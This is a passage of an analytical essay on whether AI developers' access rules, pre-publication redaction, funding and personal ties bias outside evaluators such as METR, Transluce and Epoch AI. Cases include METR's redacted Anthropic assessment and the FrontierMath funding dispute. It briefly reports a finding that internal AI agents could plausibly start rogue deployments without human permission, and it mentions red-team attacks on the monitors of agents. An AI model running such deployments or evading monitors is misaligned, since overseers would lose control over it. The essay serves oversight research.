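No published study seems to examine who receives access from AI developers and who is refused, or whether recipients publish fewer critical results. The nearest equivalent again concerns social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken funding from them or collaborated with their staff.

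Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such a tie, but 49% of the papers had at least one author with a recent tie. The top 10% of authors received 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

The companies' partners also tended to study different subjects from other researchers. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. We would expect this pattern if companies favoured research that attributes problems to users rather than to the product. But it may instead arise because experiments on sharing depend more on a platform's help, and the study acknowledges that it can't prove the companies redirected anyone. It also measured only subjects and ties, so it doesn't show whether researchers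 with ties reach conclusions more favourable to the companies than researchers without them.

### A lottery for access

A developer could find out whether its choice of researchers skews the evidence by awarding some access at random. The programmes that give credits are the obvious place to start, since Anthropic says it has many applicants for its free credits. The study could work like this:

1. Applicants describe their question and methods, and say what they would count as a serious flaw.
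2. An outside body removes unqualified applicants and dangerous projects.
3. The developer privately marks the half of the remaining applicants that it would have chosen.
4. A lottery decides who gets access, drawing equally from both halves.
5. Two years later, reviewers who don't know which half each applicant was in record what every winner found, including results that never appeared in print.

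The third step matters most. Because chance decides who gets access, the winners include researchers the company would have rejected, and their findings show what the public would otherwise have missed. In the example of the 200 groups, 30% of the company's favourites would report the flaw, compared with 50% of the others. The study would need about 93 completed projects from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. That is too many for one round of most programmes, but several companies could pool their results.

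Applicants who were not chosen would be useful too, because comparing them with those who were shows the effect of access itself. That comparison is harder to interpret, because applicants with access can run more tests and so should find more flaws, even if gratitude makes them a little gentler. To separate the effect of gratitude from that of extra testing, a foundation could buy the same amount of access for some of the applicants who were not chosen, without telling the developer who they were.

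If a company already scores its applications, a cheaper study could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. This would also measure the effect of access, but it would reveal little about the company's preferences, because the company rated both groups about equally.

Lotteries are less suitable for the deepest access. Few organisations have the skills and security to work inside a developer, and a company can't sensibly draw lots to decide who reads its training records or tests its models for biological weapons risks. OpenAI's four embedded partners are also too few for a statistical comparison. To judge whether selection skews the evidence there, readers need to know which organisations asked to take part and what the company refused to show those it admitted. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish the refusals it receives, but nobody has promised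 to list the organisations OpenAI turned away.

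## Does the developer's review before publication change what the public learns?

The developer usually reads a draft of what researchers with access have found before they publish it, and its review can change what the public learns. The company may block the report, get an awkward finding reworded until it sounds harmless, or leave the conclusion alone but remove the evidence behind it.

### What each change costs the reader

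In an invented example, outside evaluators assess 2,000 models, of which 600 (30%) have a serious flaw. They report a flaw in 480 of the flawed models (80%) and 70 of the sound ones (5%). The other 1,450 models get favourable reports, although 120 of them are flawed. If every report appears unchanged, a model with a favourable report has about an 8% chance of a serious flaw (120 out of 1,450), compared with 30% for all the models assessed.

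Suppose developers now get half of the unfavourable reports reworded as favourable. That adds 275 favourable reports, 240 of them about flawed models, so a favourable report lowers the chance that a model is flawed only to about 21% (360 out of 1,725). Readers can't tell which reports the developers changed, so they have to discount every favourable report, including those that were never changed.

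If developers withdraw those 275 reports instead, a model with a favourable report still has an 8% chance of being flawed. Of the 275 assessed models without a report, 240 are flawed, so readers who know that the assessments took place can infer that such a model has about an 87% chance of being flawed, the same as if a warning had been published. But readers who never heard of the assessments can't distinguish these models from ones that no outsider examined. If there are 18,000 unexamined models, and 30% of them are flawed, then for these readers a model without a report has about a 31% chance of being flawed, barely more than the 30% they started with.

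| What developers do | Chance of a flaw after a favourable report | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Let every report appear unchanged | 8% | No assessed model lacks a report |
| Get half of the unfavourable reports reworded | 21% | No assessed model lacks a report |
| Withdraw half of the unfavourable reports | 8% | 87% if readers knew of the assessment, 31% if they didn't |

This is why it helps to announce an assessment, and a date for its report, before the work starts. Real assessments also stall for innocent reasons, such as a broken test or a cancelled model, so a missing report would rarely be as damning as the 87% figure suggests, but the company would still have to explain it. An announcement doesn't guard against rewording, because a softened report still arrives on time and looks like any other.

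If a developer removes only the evidence from a report, these figures don't change for readers who already know how good the evaluator is. Few readers do, and they can't tell from the conclusion alone. If the evaluator caught only 40% of flaws instead of 80%, a favourable report would lower the chance of a flaw to about 21%, no better than when developers reword half of the bad news.

### A report that companies could leave silently

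All of these effects could have influenced METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust.

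Each participant could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but a fifth company could have taken part and left without readers knowing. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a company's absence from the report, as in the 31% case above. METR says it allowed undisclosed withdrawal partly because its work relies on strong relationships with companies.

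The same concern affected what METR wrote. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR gives this as an example of how its relationships with the companies influenced its judgement, though careful authors cut weak and irrelevant claims anyway, so readers may have lost nothing. If METR would have kept an equally weak flattering claim, the report was slightly more favourable to the companies than the evidence justified, even though no company had asked for a change.

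METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This was probably a greater loss to readers, because a regulator with a small staff would want to know whether one of the four companies was much worse than the others, and a report about the industry as a whole can't show that.

Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR still says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

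The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR stands by its conclusions and says the process gave it more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. METR's admissions are unusual and make it easier to trust. They also show that an evaluator can soften a report without instruction from the developer, and no contract term on redaction would prevent that.

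### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic was published on November 5, 2026, and is the clearest case of a conclusion that appeared without most of its evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

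METR controlled the methods and conclusions. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to test Anthropic's unreleased models, so it worked from records and what staff told it.

Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team shared that view. The quantitative evidence for it comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

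| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

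METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

#### What Anthropic removed

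Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power).

Much of the evidence that remained is weaker. In informal Slack polls, for example, Anthropic staff used emoji to vote that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and someone who works 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run to finish. A sceptical reader could conclude from such polls that METR's case was weak, although METR had based its judgement partly on better evidence that it could not publish.

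The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would lose little by taking METR's word for evidence that pointed clearly one way. But some members of METR's team disagreed with the main conclusion, and readers can't see whether the missing evidence gave them good reason to disagree.

Readers lost less by not seeing the hidden evidence for the headline number. METR's overall estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, and the benchmarks alone give 1.1 to 2.9, so the hidden evidence did not narrow the range much, although it may have made METR more confident in the middle of it. That evidence probably mattered more for the claims about AI's share of the acceleration and about bottlenecks, which readers can't judge well from the published figures.

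#### A threshold at exactly two

A factor of two matters at Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause.

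In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in this assessment and had not seen the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The redacted report therefore still contained enough information for outsiders to challenge the company's account.

But they could not settle the matter. METR's central estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, and its interval extends well below and above it. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. That possibility matters a great deal because the policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline. Outsiders would need more of the internal measurements to judge it.

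The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public risk report in August and the private version that METR read. The public report described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

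Neither version was false, but the public one left out the doubt about the threshold. Readers learned of that doubt because an outsider had seen both versions. The private wording was the kind of non-public information that Anthropic could have redacted from METR's work, but it became public anyway.

#### The question that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is weaker evidence of a problem than a withdrawn report would be, because Anthropic could not have been reacting to a finding, though it may already have known what the check would show. Because METR disclosed this, readers at least know that nobody outside the company has checked the division.

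### Parliament asks for the full text

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment. He gave the company until December 4 to provide it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redactions had removed highly commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other AI developers (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Sam McCandlish,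 an Anthropic co-founder, had defended the redactions in similar terms in November.

The reason is plausible, since a rival that learned which methods had produced the most progress could copy them, and the race that worries Anthropic's critics would speed up. It is less clear why this would prevent Anthropic from showing the text to a few people in confidence, as it did with METR, and White's letter did not address that possibility. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 in a second letter sent the same day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

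A committee of politicians could ask technical advisers to judge estimates of algorithmic progress that its members can't easily judge themselves, and even a lay reader could check whether the redacted passages were of the kind Anthropic described. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it would have a second reader who did not depend on Anthropic for future access.

Publishing the evidence later would address more of Anthropic's concern, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year or two. If Anthropic agreed on a date for releasing the redacted passages, outsiders could eventually check METR's judgement, and METR would write the report knowing that they would. But a later release would not help anybody decide what to do now, as Byrne's committee wants to.

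The redactions don't necessarily make the finding less independent. Anthropic's stated reason for them, keeping its training methods secret, would apply whether METR found a large acceleration or a small one. It also isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred, since rapid acceleration would alarm regulators but attract investors. Redaction would bias the record if the company removed alarming evidence and kept reassuring evidence. Evaluators could help readers judge whether this happened by marking whether each redacted item pointed towards more risk or less.

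Cotra argues in her earlier essay that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to meeting this standard. The report omitted the investigators' prompts and code, but she says a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as she could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment could not do the same, and METR itself says they have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

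Cotra hopes that rivals will copy one another's safety methods, while Anthropic wants to protect its research methods. These aims are compatible when the evidence concerns monitoring or alignment, but they conflict in an assessment of how fast a company is improving its models, because the best evidence of speed may reveal how the company achieved it.

### Unwelcome findings that reached the public

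Developers' review rights have not stopped METR from publishing severe criticism. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR said in its May review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's argument rested on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, unhelpful framing and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also miscounted one missing response as a negative one. METR's more basic objection was that the argument left out another possible danger, that AI could also speed up research substantially long before fully automating it.

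METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR told the public that Anthropic had not adequately given these reasons, although an evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company could have published only its agreement.

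METR reviewed both the original report and the changes Anthropic planned in response, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This protects against criticism being softened before the public sees it. If a company fixes its report in response to an evaluator's criticism and only the review of the new version appears, readers see a favorable review of a good report and never learn how poor the first version was.

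METR's November review of Anthropic's next risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was also critical. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but this finding still appeared in the published review.

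Security failures embarrass a company more directly. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in 2026 in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor a developer's internal AI agents. The first was at Anthropic, and the second was at OpenAI, where a colleague from Redwood Research also took part. Both found new vulnerabilities, and METR published accounts of both.

These cases show that a developer's review doesn't always remove bad news, but not how often it does, because readers see only what was published. In both the May and the November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, and a company can more easily publish criticism of its reasoning when the reviewer shares its conclusion. Anthropic would have much more to lose if METR found the risk high, so its treatment of milder reviews is an uncertain guide to what it would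 do then.

#### Evidence that nobody needs to redact

A company can withhold evidence from readers by leaving it out of its report rather than redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. That report still relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out. Readers who see no redactions in a report may wrongly assume that little is missing.

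When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, which assess whether a model might secretly undermine the people who use it, it saw text that the company withheld from the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its drafts with and without redactions. For the March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received a version with five passages missing from the public one. An evaluator who can compare the two texts can tell readers whether the omissions change the argument, without revealing what was omitted.

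### From approving the text to redacting it

METR's rights have generally improved, but some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. OpenAI's published contract terms from 2025 also required assessors to get written approval. A company with that power can withdraw a report, soften it or remove its evidence, and outsiders may not know that it did so.

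For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR kept the decision to publish, and the companies could redact only their own non-public information. On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic still had a veto over that review but did not use it. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors also mostly provide for redaction, though Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models.

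This makes the changes that readers can't detect in the invented example less likely. A developer that can only redact has less control over the wording than one with a right of approval, which can negotiate every word, and the evaluator can mark where text was removed. The evaluator can still soften the text on its own initiative, as METR did in the spring, and will have more reason to if it expects to need the developer again.

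A developer's right to redact non-public information can become a right to approve the findings, depending on how the contract defines "non-public." Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, and so are its conclusions until it publishes them. A broad enough definition would let the company redact those conclusions too. METR was free to share its main conclusions about Anthropic, and that freedom matters more to readers than any limit on the number of redactions.

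Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what a company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. Its agreement with METR has narrowed that gap considerably. The gap between what METR understands and what everyone else does depends on what Anthropic lets METR publish, and it has narrowed much less.

### Publication clauses in clinical trials

Drug companies have long paid outside doctors to run trials under contracts that give the company a say over publication. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) and Kasenda and colleagues (2016) compared the protocols that researchers submitted to ethics committees for such trials with the papers that followed. Both groups found that clauses letting the sponsor review or restrict publication were common, and that the papers seldom mentioned them, so a doctor reading one usually had no way to know that the sponsor could have stopped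 its publication.

The comparison with AI is strongest on incentives. In both medicine and AI, the company controls the product and much of the data, expects to work with the same researchers again, and can lose a lot of money over one bad result. The evidence also has similar limits in both fields. The medical studies examined what sponsors had the right to do, not how often they did it. Separate research examines whether sponsored trials report better results than others. A clause that a company never uses can still influence researchers who know about it, but nobody has measured that effect among AI evaluators.

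METR discloses more than the trial papers did by telling readers what rights the developer had and whether the developer used them. Undisclosed restrictions, the worst problem in the medical studies, are therefore a less serious problem for METR's recent work than for evaluations whose contracts remain private.

A drug company can usually publish the number of patients who had a heart attack without showing a rival how to make the drug. In an assessment of AI research, the equivalent figures may themselves be the trade secret, so a rule requiring developers to publish all the data would harm them more than it harms drug companies.

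Leading medical journals have required researchers since 2005 to enter a trial in a public registry before they enrol the first patient. Other researchers can then look for registered trials that never produced a paper. AI evaluation has no comparable registry, but a simple version would need only the evaluator's name, the developer, the question and the date the report is due, none of which is very sensitive commercially. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of frontier companies in late 2026. If it named the participants at the start, the public could tell if a company later withdrew.

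## Do the developer's money and personal ties bias the findings?

An evaluator with full control over its report can still depend on the developer for computing power or future contracts, and its staff can have friends there. These ties can affect a finding before a draft exists, so a list of redactions would not reveal their influence.

| Tie to the developer | What it could influence |
|---|---|
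| Payment for an assessment | How the evaluator scores doubtful cases, and how narrow a question it accepts |
| Free credits and computing | Which models it studies, and whether it risks a test that could cost it the account |
| Grants | Which topics it hires people to work on |
| Equity | Anything that moves the company's value, including when bad news comes out |
| Hope of future work or a job | The tone of the report, and how hard the evaluator argues over access |
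| Friendship | Whose explanation it accepts without checking |

Payment is the easiest of these influences to control, because a contract can fix the fee before the work starts. A researcher's hope of a job with the developer is much harder to control, because no money has changed hands and there may be nothing to disclose. Friendship with the developer's employees can also improve an assessment, because employees tell people they trust about undocumented problems.

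Clear scoring rules limit how much money or personal ties can bias a finding. Suppose an evaluator reads 200 transcripts, of which 20 show obvious misbehaviour and 30 are doubtful. If it counts half of the doubtful ones as misbehaviour, it reports 17.5%. If it likes the company and counts only ten, it reports 15%. An honest evaluator, however biased, has to report between 10% and 25%, so publishing the number of doubtful cases would show how far sympathy for the company could have moved the result.

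### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, its reviews of developers' own reports or its model evaluations. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It does use free tokens from developers, which it describes as significant. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its listed supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and the UK AI Security Institute. The list gives no amounts, so it does not show how much METR depends on any one donor.

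In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about four times the $17 million it was due to receive from one of its first large funding efforts, described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). With that much money, METR could pay to use public models if a developer stopped giving it free tokens. But no developer sells access to unreleased models, so METR still depends on developers for its most valuable work.

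Transluce accepts donations from AI developers' employees that METR would refuse. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted personal donations. The companies themselves gave nothing. These figures count only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so they exclude donations from former employees.

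Transluce is now examining OpenAI's alignment tests after getting nearly a third of a year's revenue from the staff of a close rival. Any bias from that money could make Transluce too harsh on OpenAI. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose donations from competitors' employees alongside its results, so readers can consider this possibility too.

Transluce has done no paid evaluations so far, but its policy allows them if it discloses the payment. In its donation appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to grow this into a sustainable business.

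Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for fair market value, never accepts a fee that depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A good argument for this is that a developer owes a fixed fee whatever the report says, whereas a donor can give less next year. But an evaluator that relies on fees needs customers, and only a few companies build frontier models.

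FAR.AI, another nonprofit that tests AI systems, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits this dependence by capping revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its annual total. It also says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

Goodfire is a venture-funded company. Menlo Ventures, also a large investor in Anthropic, led the $50 million round in which Anthropic took its stake. Goodfire's investors need it to grow, and developers are among its most obvious customers. It therefore has a stronger commercial reason than a charity to keep developers happy, though it can also win customers by finding faults they missed.

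#### Donors who own shares in developers

Some of the charitable money comes from people who have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations among its supporters, and its ban on donations from company employees does not cover investors.

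In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". In his view, public trust matters as well as actual influence, and having a charity between the investor and the evaluator may not be enough to earn that trust.

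His map of these connections can show that a donor has a stake in a company, but not that the stake changed any report's findings. It also isn't obvious which way any bias would run. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so an evaluator who wanted to please him might exaggerate the danger. These donors may differ from an oil company's owners in that respect, but readers still need to know about their investments.

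The field's future income also depends on the developers' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and that its next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. A Redwood contractor helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has shown that the prospect of future donations influenced that investigation, which damaged OpenAI. But if safety charities' funding depends on developers' share prices, a scandal that lowers a developer's share price could eventually reduce funding for its critics.

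Relying on one donor is a separate problem. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, roughly 96% of all donations with a stated amount. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says gains from these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Transluce, by contrast, holds no equity in AI developers.

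### The rules for financial auditors

Companies pay their own financial auditors, so the accounting profession has had to decide which other ties are acceptable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor could judge impartially. METR's conflict of interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, similarly has staff write down the details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. METR applies this test to itself, whereas the commission can penalise an auditor who fails its test.

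The detailed rules for auditors of listed companies are mostly stricter than those that AI evaluators have published.

| Tie | Rule for financial auditors | Published rules of AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The client pays, but the fee may not depend on the result | METR accepts no fee; Apollo Research accepts none that depends on the result |
| Reliance on one client | Under the international ethics code, extra checks if one client provides over 15% of fees for two years running; the auditor normally has to leave after five | FAR.AI caps all for-profit developers together at 10%; Transluce publishes the share but sets no cap |
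| Shares | US rules bar the people on an audit, and their spouses and dependents, from owning any in the client | Transluce recuses staff if they or these relatives have a significant interest; Apollo Research recuses staff with a financial interest |
| A job with the client | In the US, a one-year wait before someone from the audit team takes a senior financial reporting role there | No waiting period in Transluce's policy or Apollo Research's published norms |
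| Long relationships | In the US, the lead partner has to rotate off after five years | No rotation in either document |
| Friendship | Under the international code, auditors must raise close relationships with influential people at the client | Transluce staff must report potential conflicts; METR asks what a reasonable outsider would think |

The lack of a waiting period matters most, because AI companies recruit from the same small group of people who evaluate them. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of the company. OpenAI itself sets the cooling-off periods for the embedded assessors who evaluate it.

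#### Friends and shared offices

Financial auditors also spend weeks in their clients' buildings, so METR's workspace at Anthropic would not break accounting rules. But an auditor can become too sympathetic to a client after a long or close relationship, a risk the international code calls a "familiarity threat". METR has said that its working relationships with companies affected some of its judgement calls, so the risk is real even for an evaluator that accepts no payment.

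Funders can also have close personal ties to developers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025. Evaluators can have ties to one another too. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. A second evaluator's opinion may therefore be less independent than it looks.

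Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated its grants to list family, romantic partners, close friends, mentors and former employers wherever these overlapped with their grants, and to update the list every year. A rule about shares and salaries would miss most of these ties. An evaluator could require the same list, keep it internal to protect staff privacy, and report how many people worked on an assessment, how many had a close friend or partner at the company, and how many stepped aside.

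### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's money concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created to measure what frontier models can do. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the explanation. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

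The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI granted it only ahead of announcing its o3 model. The public learned of OpenAI's support on December 20, according to Slashdot's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*. OpenAI used the benchmark to promote o3, which scored 25.2% when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch AI did not explain then that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

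The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a claim that more than 60 mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath were unaware of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. The claim comes from *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by an Epoch AI contractor using the name Meemi. The discussion there also quotes a November Ars Technica article, which said the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train against them.

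Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had specifically prevented it from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later added that the contract would have let it tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch AI didn't name the company, but not why so many contributors didn't know there was a sponsor.

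The secrecy did harm even if OpenAI never misused its access. A mathematician who knew about the sponsor could have declined to take part, and a journalist could have asked who had seen the answers. Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. It now lists its work for companies, so readers can see these relationships before relying on the results, though it may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. The list for 2026 includes two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. When choosing partners, Epoch AI also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

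### Measured effects of sponsorship

Medicine has the best statistics on whether a company's money changes findings. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without the manufacturer's sponsorship.

| Outcome | How much more often sponsored studies were favourable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
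| Results on whether the product works | 1.27 times | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |

A ratio of 1.34 would mean that if 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones did. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might have had no effect on them, or the opposite effect. Sponsored studies also more often had conclusions that were more positive than their data.

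Lundh and colleagues could not say exactly what caused the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak rival or a badly chosen dose of a good one. Some of the difference might also arise because companies fund trials of products that already look promising.

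An experiment with forensic experts better isolates the effect on judgement. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference was larger on the scale that required more personal judgement.

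The experiment resembles AI evaluation more than a drug trial does, because AI evaluators, like the experts in the experiment, read records and decide how dangerous the subject looks. Nobody pays METR to take a side, but an evaluator with a developer as a client is in a similar position to those experts. The experiment also supports using scoring rules that leave few doubtful cases.

#### Studies of AI research

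The evidence on AI research mostly shows how common company funding is. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) traced the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies at some point. They compared the companies' methods with the tobacco industry's but did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions.

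*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined the topics of 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. The companies' research concentrated on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the product. This finding concerns papers by the companies' own staff, so it may not apply to outsiders with company grants.

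Nobody seems to have done for AI papers what Lundh and colleagues did for drug trials. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could give the same transcripts to 100 experienced evaluators, tell half that the developer was paying and the other half that a foundation was, then compare their scores. The researchers would need to explain the deception afterwards, as in the courtroom experiment.

### Do disclosure and good intentions solve the problem?

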